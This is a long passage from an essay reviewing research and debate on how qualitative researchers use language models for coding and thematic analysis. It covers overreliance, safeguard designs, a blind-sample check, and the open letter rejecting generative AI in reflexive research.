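Many teams code a sample themselves before they see any of the model's codes. This gives them their own codebook, but they still see the model's codes first for the rest of the data. If the sample is the first few interviews, the team also hasn't formed its own interpretation of anything that comes up only in later ones. Sampling random passages from every interview avoids the second problem, but the analyst then reads each passage with less context.

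### The model as a second reader

Once a team has its own codes, it can ask a model to suggest ones it missed. In the medical students' study, 94 of GPT-4o's codes matched nothing in the human codebook and 36 of those were reasonable, so the students had to read about 2.6 unmatched codes to find each reasonable one. A stronger model would probably improve that ratio. The counts do not show whether any of the 36 changed how the students understood the focus group.

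*Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024) describes a more targeted version, in which researchers look for new codes in the messages that a person and a model coded differently. The researchers read these messages, made notes and labels independently, and agreed on codes through discussion. They then developed the concepts further using both their own ideas and the model's. They also had a model generate new codes and themes alone, but after an expert review they chose to report the collaborative results. That choice reflects the team's judgement and is not an independent test of quality. The procedure also skips every message on which the person and the model agreed, so it will not catch a misreading they share.

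For *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 qualitative researchers about three arrangements: coding without AI, coding first and having AI review the result, and reviewing codes that AI had made. Coding without AI was the most popular, though the researchers were also open to AI suggestions that they could accept or reject. Many were uncomfortable with AI reviewing codes they had already made, because it undermined their professional identity and their sense of owning the analysis.

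These preferences complicate efforts to prevent overreliance, because the researchers were more comfortable with the arrangement that exposes them to anchoring. Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a prototype that generated themes automatically may have shaped the participants' answers. The participants' discomfort might also depend on what the model does. A list of passages that the analyst left uncoded may feel less like supervision than a verdict on each code would.

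### Discussing disagreements instead of approving suggestions

Ornelas and colleagues propose a model-first workflow in which researchers discuss the model's codes and use them to "stimulate, but not dictate" their own thinking. Researchers have to say why a code should stay, which makes them less likely to slip from interpreting the data into approving the model's codes. The workflow protects less against anchoring, because researchers have read the data but not coded it before they see the model's codes.

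The evidence for this procedure is expert opinion. In a 2025 workshop, 25 experienced software engineering researchers discussed its opportunities and limitations and made recommendations. They did not compare its results with those of another procedure.

The CollabCoder paper does report a comparison. In the tool, two coders work separately and cannot see each other's codes until both have finished. CollabCoder then shows their codes side by side, along with the words each coder marked as support, and sorts the pairs of codes by similarity. If the coders cannot agree on a final code, GPT-3.5 suggests three based on the passage and both coders' codes.

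*CollabCoder* (2024) reports a test with eight pairs of people, most of whom were beginners or had no experience of qualitative analysis. Each pair coded 15 book reviews with CollabCoder and 15 with Atlas.ti Web, a commercial program in which coders can see each other's codes throughout. On average, pairs discussed all 15 codes with CollabCoder and 4.5 with Atlas.ti, and spent about 24 minutes on discussion with CollabCoder and 11 with Atlas.ti.

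CollabCoder's layout made people talk about passages they would otherwise have skipped, but it is less clear that they talked about meaning. One pair took turns, using one coder's wording on the first review and the other's on the next. Agreement after discussion was almost perfect, but only because the tool replaces both coders' codes with the one they settled on. No one in the study judged whether the final codes were better.

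Some pairs also used GPT-3.5's suggestions to end their discussions. One pair used them for every initial and final code, which the paper calls "swift but less cautious". The two members of another pair wrote 93% and 80% of their initial codes themselves, but the pair then took 80% of its final codes from GPT-3.5's proposals. Those proposals drew on the pair's own codes, so accepting one did not mean adopting an outside reading. But two people who disagree about what a passage means can use a blended wording to avoid finding out why. The developers suggest showing such proposals only when coders ask for them, or having coders decide first and then using the model to tidy the wording.

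### Suggestions on request and a required first answer

Schroeder and colleagues found that coding was most unanimous when labels were already highlighted, so hiding suggestions at first is a sensible precaution. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for features that interrupt quick acceptance. A tool can make people ask for a suggestion, wait for it, or enter their own answer before seeing it. These features mainly address anchoring and the habit of approving whatever is on the screen.

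One experiment compared all three forms of forcing with showing the AI's suggestion immediately. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Most had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people whose interface used forcing. People without AI chose it 49% of the time.

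Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. It did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that requiring an answer works better than making people click a button.

In coding, though, clicking a button can quickly become routine. CollabCoder waits about five seconds after a coder selects the code box before showing its suggestions, to give the coder time to think. The reviews in its test were 400 to 700 characters long, which takes most people about 20 to 30 seconds to read, so a coder who clicked before reading would have seen the suggestions long before finishing. On average, participants used a suggestion as their code, or as the basis for one, 77% of the time. Several said they preferred to read the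 text first, but the researchers saw some beginners rely on the suggestions to form their codes, and experts accept them when unsure what a passage meant. Requiring coders to give their own answer first is harder to bypass, although someone in a hurry can type anything.

SenseMate, a coding tool for community organisations, combines cognitive forcing with explanations. It recommends themes and shows the reasons for each, using small models trained for the purpose instead of a large language model. In the master's thesis *SenseMate*, Overney (2023) concluded from 13 user-testing sessions that cognitive forcing and easily understood explanations can minimise overreliance. The sessions served to improve the design over three rounds, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

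*SenseMate*, by Overney, Saldías and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 180 novices. Recommendations and explanations raised agreement between coders by 29% and the match with expert labels by 10%, but added 49 seconds per passage. Matching experts is a better test than matching the model, but the developers had trained the models on experts' labels for the same kind of material, so a novice who accepted every recommendation could also have moved closer to the experts. The tool helped novices apply themes as experts do, but the experiment doesn't establish whether forcing kept them thinking.

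A tool can also show only part of the reasoning behind a suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. All of them saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. They address the appeal of fluent answers because people have to supply some of the argument themselves. A coding tool could do the same by showing a code and the relevant words, then asking the analyst to write down why they fit. However, both tasks in the study had answers that people could check. An analyst might also find it easy to write a reason for any plausible code.

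### Competing codes and a model that argues back

When a tool suggests several codes for a passage, instead of one to accept or reject, the analyst has to compare readings. This should help when many different codes would be acceptable. But the suggestions come from one model, so they may all miss the same things. CollabCoder already lists several suggestions for each passage, and its users still took most of their codes from the list or based them on it.

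Analysts could also use a model to search for evidence against their own codes. In the invented study of dementia carers, the researcher first coded the daughter's remark as "not wanting to burden the nurse". A model prompted to find evidence against that code might have returned the daughter's comment, a page later, that the nurse "writes everything down". This is one of the few interface features that could expose an omission, because it directs the analyst to text that neither the analyst nor the model had coded.

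*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas on a simpler task, in which 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered once before getting one of three kinds of AI help. A recommender gave its answer and the words that counted for and against it. An analyser showed evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely. A devil's advocate showed only evidence against the person's answer, even when the AI agreed with it, and pointed to an alternative.

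The best form depended on how accurate the AI was. Some people worked with an AI that was 65% accurate, compared with roughly 80% for people working alone. When this AI was wrong, people made fewer mistakes with the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. For people who worked with a 90% accurate AI, the recommender led to the most accurate final answers. With both AIs, the devil's advocate made people more likely to end up wrong when the AI was right.

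This result supports using plain suggestions when an analyst applies a precise codebook with a strong current model. It is less relevant to interpretive coding, but constant objections cause problems there too. If the model generates an objection to every code, the objections don't show the analyst which codes are weak. The model can also generate fluent arguments both for and against a code, so the analyst may defer to the objection.

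### Confidence displays

A confidence display is meant to reduce the work of checking by directing analysts to the codes that most need scrutiny. It could also counter the impression that every code is equally sound.

In their study of diabetes meals, Chen, Luo and Sra showed participants the AI's suggestion alone, then gave six groups of 18 people different kinds of support. People who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own became significantly more accurate. People who answered reflective questions written by the AI did not, although reflection questions reduced acceptance of wrong advice in Ren's experiment with undergraduates. With groups this small, a moderate benefit would be easy to miss. Participants were also seeing each question for the third time when they received the support, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering their answers.

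Confidence in a code is harder to define. One substitute is to run the model several times and see whether its answer changes. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers for evidence of four concepts, using a majority vote over ten runs. With their best prompt, voting raised agreement with two experts only from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.61. They see more value in using split votes to flag unstable decisions for a person to review.

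The experiment tested the model, not the reviewers, so it provides no evidence that flags improve people's decisions. Tang and colleagues also warn that a consistent answer can be wrong. Strong recent models mostly give the same answer each time, so such flags will become rarer even if the unflagged codes are no better.

Analysts can also record their confidence in each code. CollabCoder let coders rate theirs from 1 to 5 so that they could find ambiguous passages later. Most coders saw little use for the ratings, and one forgot about them among the other things they had to do in the tool.

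### Links from each code to its passage

A link to the source text makes the model's codes easier to check. QualAnalyzer, which works inside Google Sheets, puts each segment of data in its own row and has the model code each row separately. The sheet keeps the text beside the model's answer, and the tool records the prompt.

*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* shows how a tool that keeps a quotation for each mention of a topic can help researchers investigate a disagreement between a model and human analysts. GPT-5.2 counted 40 or 41 mentions of consent, depending on the run, in 23 interviews, while the published human analysis found 28 in 30 interviews. Researchers can read the quotations for the extra mentions and decide whether the model overcounted or people missed some. The paper does not settle which happened. It shows that researchers can trace the model's decisions,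 but does not test whether they do or whether this improves their judgement.

Links from codes to quotations can help analysts notice when the two don't match. One researcher using DeTAILS reported that "the code was fine, but the quote I felt didn't align". DeTAILS also discards any quotation it cannot find word for word in the source. But a link leads only to text the model quoted. It works better if it opens the full transcript at that point, with the surrounding uncoded passages visible, and better still if the analyst reads those passages.

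### Eighteen researchers and a perfect score

The DeTAILS tool guides a researcher through a whole thematic analysis. The model proposes concepts, codes, clusters of codes and finally themes. At every stage, the researcher can edit the output or give written feedback and ask for another attempt. *DeTAILS* reports a test with 18 qualitative researchers, six each at novice, proficient and expert level. Each used the tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse 30 Reddit discussions from a community they knew.

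The developers used F1 scores to measure how much the researchers changed the model's output, with 1 meaning no change. The average was 0.90 for the first round of coding and 0.97 when the model applied the edited codebook to the remaining posts. For themes, it was 1.00 for all 18 researchers, so none of them made a change that affected the score.

This could reflect the quality of the themes, because the model built them from codes and clusters the researchers had already corrected. It could also reflect deference or the circumstances. The researchers worked on themes near the end of a session of more than two hours, the analysis was not for publication, and one of the tool's developers was present. No comparison group built themes from the same codes without suggestions.

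The analysts probably showed some deference or indifference. Braun and Clarke expect analysts to rearrange and discard the most when developing themes, and a set of codes can usually support more than one good arrangement. Martinez Montes and colleagues found that models from the same year produced themes of uneven quality, so at least some of the themes in the 18 analyses could probably have been improved.

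The developers could find out by moving a few codes into the wrong themes before showing them to the next 18 researchers. If most of them put the codes back, their agreement on the rest would be better evidence of quality.

Other results have the same weakness. The researchers finished in about 33 minutes, compared with an estimated seven to eight hours by hand, and rated the tool 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. The interviews are more informative about interpretation. They led the developers to conclude that the researchers had mostly questioned the AI's output instead of their own assumptions, which reflexive thematic analysis requires them to question. The developers recommend adding pauses, prompts for writing memos, space for researchers to state their own standpoint, and a way to skip the AI at any stage, but they had not yet tested these changes.

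### A check on 200 passages

A team can measure its own reliance on the model without new tools. Suppose it is assigning one code from a codebook to each of 200 passages. It picks 40 at random from all the interviews and codes them without seeing the model's codes. It reviews the model's codes for the other 160 as usual, then compares its final codes with the model's.

| | Coded blind | Reviewed |
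|---|---|---|
| Passages | 40 | 160 |
| Same code as the model | 18 (45%) | 136 (85%) |
| Different code | 22 | 24 |

If the team had agreed with the model as often as it did when coding blind, it would have matched the model on about 72 of the 160 reviewed passages. It matched on 136. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 40 blind passages, the true rate of unaided agreement could plausibly be from 30% to 60%, but even 60% would give only 96 matches.

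The gap is a sign that the model's suggestions are changing the team's codes, but it is not proof of deference, because some of the extra agreement may come from useful corrections. Choosing the 40 blind passages at random, instead of using the first 40, spreads them throughout the project, so the team doesn't code them all at the start, when it may be less familiar with the codebook.

In inductive coding, people can word the same idea differently. A blind coder might write "hiding the bad nights" where the model has "concealing night-time problems", while a reviewer would leave the model's phrase unchanged. If the team counted only identical codes as agreement, blind coders would appear to agree with the model much less than reviewers do, even if everyone read the passages alike. The team therefore has to merge codes that mean the same thing before counting.

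*A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) describes how to merge codes with a language model's help and compare coders without treating anyone's codes as correct. *LLMCode* uses intersection over union, which divides what both coders marked by what either marked. If a person gives a passage three codes, the model gives it four, and two of these match, the overlap is two out of five distinct codes, or 40%. Someone should check the merges by hand, because a program that treats "ableism" and "bias" as the same code would hide the kind of difference the team is looking for.

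Blind adjudication can show what the gap means. A colleague who knows the interviews but has seen neither set of codes receives the 22 passages on which the blind coders and the model differed. Each passage comes with both codes in random order, and the colleague can prefer one, call both defensible or reject both. Martinez Montes and colleagues hid the source of their codes in a similar way. The team should also write all the codes in the same style, because if the model always uses gerunds, its codes are easy to recognise.

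Suppose the colleague prefers the team's code for 12 passages and the model's for 4, and finds both defensible for 6. At the disagreement rate from blind coding, the team would have disagreed with the model on 88 of the 160 reviewed passages, and the team's code would have been better on about 48 of them (88 × 12/22). But the reviewers changed only 24 codes. Even if every change was an improvement, about 24 passages still have a weaker code than the team would have written without the model. In that case, the team should recode at least the passages that matter most to its findings.

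If the colleague prefers the model's code for 12 passages and the team's for 4, the same calculation gives only about 16 reviewed passages where the team's own code would have been better. The 24 changes could have covered all of them, so the gap may consist mostly of useful corrections, and the team might do better to clarify its codebook. These estimates are rough because they depend on one person's 22 judgements. If the colleague finds both codes defensible for most passages, the suggestions are narrowing the range of readings without adding errors, which matters mainly for reflexive analysis.

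### What the safeguards cost

Suppose it takes three minutes to code a passage from scratch, one minute to review a model's code, and three minutes to adjudicate a disagreement. These are the costs for 200 passages:

| Procedure | Time | Saved compared with coding by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Code everything by hand | 10 h | – |
| Review all of the model's codes | 3 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min |
| Code 40 blind, review 160, adjudicate 22 | 5 h 46 min | 4 h 14 min |
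| Code everything by hand, then compare with the model | 13 h 20 min | None (3 h 20 min longer) |

The sampling check keeps nearly two thirds of the saving. Coding everything first loses all of it, so a team that does this needs another reason to use the model, such as finding what its own analysts missed. Interface features also add time, and SenseMate's 49 extra seconds per passage would add 2 hours and 43 minutes over 200 passages.

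Safeguards also have to be tolerable to the people who use them. In the experiment with meals, participants found the interfaces with forcing more complex than those that showed suggestions immediately. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that forcing and similar strategies tend to demand extra effort, which makes them hard to sustain in everyday work. One expert who tried CollabCoder, however, disliked AI suggestions partly because picking up nuances in a text is "fun", and a tool that supplies codes takes away some of that fun.

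Most of the tests lasted no more than a few hours, with a researcher watching or paying for each answer. A doctoral student working alone might soon turn such features off. The student may be more likely to keep coding a small random sample of passages without seeing the model's codes than to keep answering a prompt on every code, because the sample takes a fixed amount of time and a supervisor can check that it was done.

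## Should language models be kept out of interpretive analysis altogether?

Safeguards against overreliance assume that a model may take part in the analysis, and many qualitative researchers reject that assumption for interpretive work. In December 2025, *Qualitative Inquiry* published an open letter from 419 of them in 32 countries, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). Its five authors include Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis and want to keep language models out of it. The letter argues that reflexive methods need a subjective researcher who reflects on their own standpoint, and that generative AI is therefore not "methodologically congruent" with them.

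### Three grounds for refusal

The letter gives three reasons, which *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) summarises for software engineers. First, a model generates text from statistical patterns and cannot make meaning, so it cannot be reflexive. Second, qualitative research is a distinctly human practice, in which people study people to understand them and their social world. Third, the big AI companies harm the environment and exploit workers in the Global South. The letter concludes that generative AI is inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding.

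A better model could weaken the claim that models cannot make meaning, but it would not affect the claim that people must do the analysis, which could hold even if a model's themes were as good as anyone's.

In the invented study of dementia carers, the researcher gradually worked out that some carers keep quiet about bad nights because of what the nurse's record might lead to. Suppose a model, given the same transcripts, generated an identical report, and someone approved it after a quick look. Readers would learn the same things from both reports, but in the second case nobody would have changed their mind about the daughter, and nobody could say from memory which carers the theme does not fit. Anyone who thinks research exists to produce findings will see little wrong with that, but most of the research has not been done if its purpose is for people to come to understand other people.

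### Can a model make meaning?

"Making meaning" can refer to two abilities. One is producing an interpretation that informed readers find illuminating, which models do unevenly. Evaluators in Martinez Montes and colleagues' study praised the model-generated theme "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the idea of ableism in one disabled student's remark. Readers can judge a theme without knowing how it arose, so knowing that models work by statistical prediction isn't enough to tell how good their interpretations are.

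The other ability is interpreting from a standpoint. When Ho studied domestic helpers in Hong Kong, he could ask how his own past as an employer and a junior nurse affected his reading. A model can generate a paragraph that begins "As a former nurse", but the paragraph would be false because the model has no such past. An essay in Inside Higher Ed describes systems like ChatGPT as "multitudes absent of a self", without the describable point of view that helps readers trust qualitative findings. Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026) add in *From bullshit to friction* that models' explanations of themselves do not reliably describe how they produced their output. Asking a model to state its assumptions is therefore a poor substitute for a researcher's reflection.

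De Paoli thinks critics are asking the wrong question, and instead asks whether an artificial system can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Alan Turing made a similar move in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's.

Turing also answered a list of objections, and De Paoli finds most of them repeated in the literature against language models. Some critics object that a model lacks real understanding. De Paoli replies that nobody can inspect understanding in other people either, so researchers should judge the analysis by accepted standards. A colleague claimed that models would never understand irony. De Paoli answers that many people don't either, and that claims of impossibility need evidence. If critics say a model merely simulates analysis, De Paoli would check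 whether it produces new and useful insights.

These replies work well against predictions about what models will never produce. They work less well against the argument about standpoint, because reflexive analysis has requirements for whoever produces the answers as well as for the answers themselves. Turing's test compares only the answers, so the two identical reports on dementia carers would both pass it.

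The two sides also use the word "reflexivity" differently. De Paoli applies it to explaining technical choices, such as reusing familiar scripts, and suggests that the reasons a model generates for merging two codes could be part of the system's reflexivity. Such a record helps readers retrace an analysis, but Braun and Clarke use "reflexivity" to mean analysts' examination of their own assumptions, which a log of settings cannot replace.

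De Paoli also proposes studying the person and the model as one hybrid system. That would suit research on overreliance if researchers measure what the person adds. If the person approves everything the model produces, the themes are all the model's, and comparing them with a human team's themes will not reveal that the person added nothing.

### Opacity and the cost of checking

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, Nguyen and Welch (2026) ask what kind of technology a language model is and whether it suits qualitative analysis. They conclude that uncritical adoption would bring unacceptable risks to knowledge, and that interpreting meaning is inherently human. De Paoli quotes their claim that technical improvements, better prompts and larger scale cannot overcome the limits of current models, because those limits come from the models' basic design.

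That claim was too pessimistic insofar as it covers invented quotations, because the strongest current models rarely misquote their sources. Nguyen and Welch's warning that researchers place unwarranted trust in models has held up better, since people in experiments by Skitka and others followed wrong advice even from systems they knew could make mistakes.

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, base their case mainly on the models' opacity and the work of checking their output. Companies do not disclose what data they trained their models on or how they set them up, so researchers cannot fully document a central tool of their analysis. Researchers also have to check all of the output for errors and search for what the model left out, which takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Research ethics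 generally requires benefits to outweigh risks, and Couto Teixeira and colleagues doubt that the remaining benefit is large enough.

Readers can compare an interpretation with its quotations without knowing how the model works, although they still could not tell what the model had overlooked. This is a better answer to the complaint about opacity than De Paoli's, which is that people trust many things whose workings they cannot see, such as aeroplanes. Aeroplanes have accident records and inspectors, while a shallow theme can stay in the literature unnoticed.

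How much time a language model saves after its work is checked depends on the kind of analysis. A team applying a precise codebook may need only a blind sample to confirm that the model's labels are good enough. The argument that checking uses up the time saved is much stronger for reflexive analysis, where a proper check takes nearly as long as coding.

### Does the refusal cover codebooks and content analysis?

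Readers of the open letter disagree about its scope. Its title mentions only reflexive research, but De Paoli points out that the letter also says qualitative research "should remain a distinctly human practice", without limiting the claim to reflexive research.

Karhu and colleagues take the letter to reject AI only for "Big-Q" research, which treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. They consider AI potentially useful for "small-q" research, which applies standards such as objectivity and replicability to qualitative data. Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine introduced this distinction, and Fine is also one of the letter's authors.

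The letter's first two grounds have much less force for small-q work such as content analysis, which often involves counting how many texts fall into each category. If a ministry wants to know how many of 70,000 replies mention bus fares, a model needs no standpoint to find them, and researchers can measure its mistakes. Without a model, the ministry might have hired assistants, and nobody would have reported their standpoints. The objection about harm to workers and the environment applies with equal force to small-q work.

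Karhu and colleagues suggest using a model as an extra coder and comparing its codes with those of a person who has coded the same data independently. They also think researchers could leave people out if several models agree closely enough, which would eliminate human bias and leave only the models' bias. The second idea is risky because researchers can't detect a bias the models share by checking whether they agree.

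The distinction between small-q and Big-Q work also doesn't match which analyses need sustained thought. Karhu and colleagues list Glaser's grounded theory as small-q and Charmaz's as Big-Q, yet Glaser's method relies on constant comparisons and memos, which someone approving a model's codes can skip. A team using a codebook to develop an interpretation has the same problem. Ernst and Treude (2026) argue that researchers should adapt AI support to the data and research strategy, which is harder to state as a rule but fits these cases better.

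### What the replies defend

*Qualitative Inquiry* published at least three replies within three months of the letter, and all three oppose a complete ban. One of them is *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, accepts the concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm but denies that they justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh wants the debate to focus on epistemic authority (here, who decides what the data mean) and to distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led practices. On this view, researchers who ask a chatbot for finished themes have handed over that authority, but they may keep it if they develop the themes themselves and ask the chatbot to challenge them.

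In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI can legitimately support reflexive analysis if researchers use it critically and keep close control. They compare it with earlier analysis software and warn that rejecting it completely would isolate qualitative research from wider developments.

*Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises another paper in which Nguyen-Trung and Friese develop this position. They agree with critics that asking a chatbot to code a dataset only imitates analysis. But they see coding as a way to cope with the limits of human memory, which models do not share. They propose that researchers instead question the data in conversation with a model. The model retrieves passages, summarises them and offers contrasts, while the researcher explains what they mean and decides which patterns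 become themes. They argue that researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues, so "reflexivity is not a state of cognitive isolation".

Coding makes analysts attend to passages they might otherwise skim, so analysts who hand it to a model lose more than an aid to memory. Comparing a model to a book or a colleague is also imperfect. A book on theory doesn't offer a ready-made reading of a particular set of interviews. A colleague may offer one, but the researcher can ask what experiences it comes from.

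*Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) objects that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge. Researchers have long accepted some distance, since transcripts leave out gestures and tone. A model's summary adds to that distance because it also keeps some words and drops others. A summary of the dementia interviews could easily have omitted the daughter's remark that the nurse "writes everything down".

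Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer argue in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* that language models' sensitivity to context suits qualitative work, whether or not the models understand anything. They see these models as the latest step in a longer history of computational text analysis. Qualitative researchers began using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, more than a decade ago. They then adopted word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Early embeddings gave a word the same numbers everywhere, so "state" was identical in "nation state" and "static state". Current language models adjust the numbers to the surrounding text. Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to use models to find alternative readings and cases that contradict a theme.

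This history is good evidence that computation and interpretation are compatible. It is less reassuring about overreliance, because a topic model's output could hardly be mistaken for a finished analysis. A researcher who got the list "nurse, night, form, home" had to go back to the interviews to find out what connected the words, whereas a chatbot can supply the connection in a polished paragraph.

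Ibrahim and colleagues also defend a narrower practice than most researchers probably follow. They prefer models that researchers can run on their own computers, including fully open ones whose developers publish the training data, and they are quite sympathetic to advice to avoid ChatGPT. In *Voices of Researchers*, however, ChatGPT was by far the most often mentioned tool of its kind. Publishing the training data only partly answers Couto Teixeira and colleagues' complaint, because nobody can read billions of words and work out from them how a model will interpret one carer's remark.

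### Can a model provoke reflexivity?

Ahluwalia and colleagues accept that models cannot do reflexive analysis, but they suggest using a model as a devil's advocate whose unfamiliar readings make researchers question their own assumptions.

Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, gives an example from a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions. The AI classified a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, but the human analysts had dismissed the anecdote. The disagreement led the researchers to reconsider what counts as reasoning.

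This is a good example of a model's output prompting people to think, but the researchers had their own reading to compare with it. If they had seen the model's label first, they might have had no disagreement to discuss. The example supports comparing independent analyses rather than starting from a model's codes.

Goh also reports that the AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. That matters for studies that aim for consistent labels, but it does not answer the open letter, because reflexive analysis does not aim for agreement. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, who themselves defend AI use, criticise researchers for using agreement scores to prove that AI works in reflexive analysis.

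Some participants in the debate have commercial or professional interests in it. Goh runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, and Karhu and colleagues note that Friese represents a start-up in the field. Braun and Clarke have a professional stake in the method they developed. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to give independent tests more weight than either side's experience.

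### When critical attention lapses

The replies defend AI use only under certain conditions. Greenhalgh's distinction favours human-led analysis, Friese and colleagues require close control, and Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to keep control of the interpretation. Researchers who rely too much on AI can stop meeting these conditions without noticing.

Being formally in charge of an analysis does not show whether a researcher exercised judgement. The 18 researchers who tested DeTAILS were formally in charge of their analyses, but the result would have been the same if nobody had reviewed the themes.

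Glessmer finds the case for conversational analysis thought-provoking but worries that researchers under time pressure can easily be too uncritical of plausible output. Time pressure did not increase deference in Shaw and Nave's short experiment, but during a long project, boredom or a long run of good suggestions could just as well make researchers less critical.

Nguyen-Trung and Friese respond to this danger by asking researchers to keep checking whether the output fits the data and whether it overlooks contrary cases. This advice is sensible, but someone who has stopped thinking critically about the summaries may also do the checks uncritically.

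Ibrahim and colleagues offer a more robust check, a version of the blind sample in which researchers analyse a subset of the data independently and compare the result with the model-assisted analysis. A sharp difference would alert researchers who had not noticed their attention slipping. In reflexive work, it would be a reason to return to the interviews, but it would not prove that either reading was wrong.

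A complete ban is easier to follow than such procedures, because a researcher who never opens the tool does not have to judge whether each use is still critical. But a ban also excludes uses that carry little danger. Glessmer opposes using generative AI for qualitative analysis but can see the value of asking it to find a half-remembered quotation. A researcher who uses it only for that search, and then reads the passage in the transcript, still does the interpreting.

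### Harm to workers and the environment

The letter's third ground applies well beyond reflexive research, because if using language models does too much harm, that is also a reason not to use them for content analysis or email. The letter, as quoted in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), acknowledges that this objection is more ethical than methodological but calls it "interconnected" with the other two. The connection may be that even a small harm is unjustified if a model has nothing legitimate to contribute. Someone who rejects the first two grounds would have to weigh the harm against the benefits.

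Karhu and colleagues cite research by Miceli and colleagues on the people who prepare data for AI systems, some of whom face disturbing material, low pay and wage theft. They also cite Wheeler's argument that individual researchers cannot be expected to resist exploitative systems alone. This argument supports regulation and ethical alternatives. Greenhalgh likewise calls for governance to address the risks.

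Researchers can reduce some of the harm by choosing smaller models, which need less energy, or models trained on data obtained with consent. These choices can make errors harder to avoid, because the models that invented quotations in earlier tests included small ones that researchers could run themselves. A team that chooses a small model for ethical reasons may need to check its output more carefully.

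### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

| Disagreement | What evidence could do |
|---|---|
| Do researchers learn as much about interviews by discussing them with a model as by coding them? | Test both groups on the interviews without giving them the transcripts |
| Do researchers stay critical throughout a project? | Compare assisted analysis with independently analysed samples from early and late in the project |
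| Does a model acting as devil's advocate make researchers more reflexive? | Compare their memos with those of researchers who work alone, if both sides can agree on what good reflexivity looks like |
| Is the harm worth the benefit? | Estimate both, though people will still weigh them differently |
| Does interpretation require a human standpoint? | Show how good a model's interpretations are, but not whether that is enough |
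| Should people be the ones to interpret other people's accounts? | Very little |

Karhu and colleagues think it very likely that people learn less by reading AI output than by working directly with the data. An experiment could test this claim. If researchers who used a model knew the interviews just as well as those who coded them without one, one important argument for refusing to use models would fail. If they knew much less, even researchers with no objection in principle would have a strong practical reason to keep models out of interpretive work.

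Evidence about overreliance could therefore strengthen the case for refusal but could not fully defeat it. A signatory could accept that careful researchers keep thinking critically when they use a model and still hold that people should do reflexive analysis themselves.

Part of that position is true by definition. If reflexive thematic analysis means interpretation by a researcher who examines their own standpoint, then themes that a model produced and someone merely approved do not qualify. But researchers could give that procedure another name, as Nguyen-Trung and Friese in effect do when they propose a new way of working. The definition helps readers know how a study was done, but it does not show that the other procedure is worthless.

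The deeper disagreement is over the purpose of interpretive research. Karhu and colleagues ask whether it is to produce texts quickly or to understand the world better. Few defenders of AI would say it is to produce texts quickly. Goh worries that refusing to use AI leaves many people's experiences unexamined, because most teams don't have time to read hundreds of transcripts by hand. In the classroom study, the researchers estimated that their analysis would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year.

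If the goal is to learn what large numbers of people say, a model that has processed every transcript may serve those people better than a researcher who had time for 30. This doesn't meet the goal of having someone understand them, because no person has read the other transcripts. A team could pursue both goals by having people interpret a sample closely and using a model to search the rest for cases that contradict their interpretations, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks every participant in reflexive research is owed a human reading.
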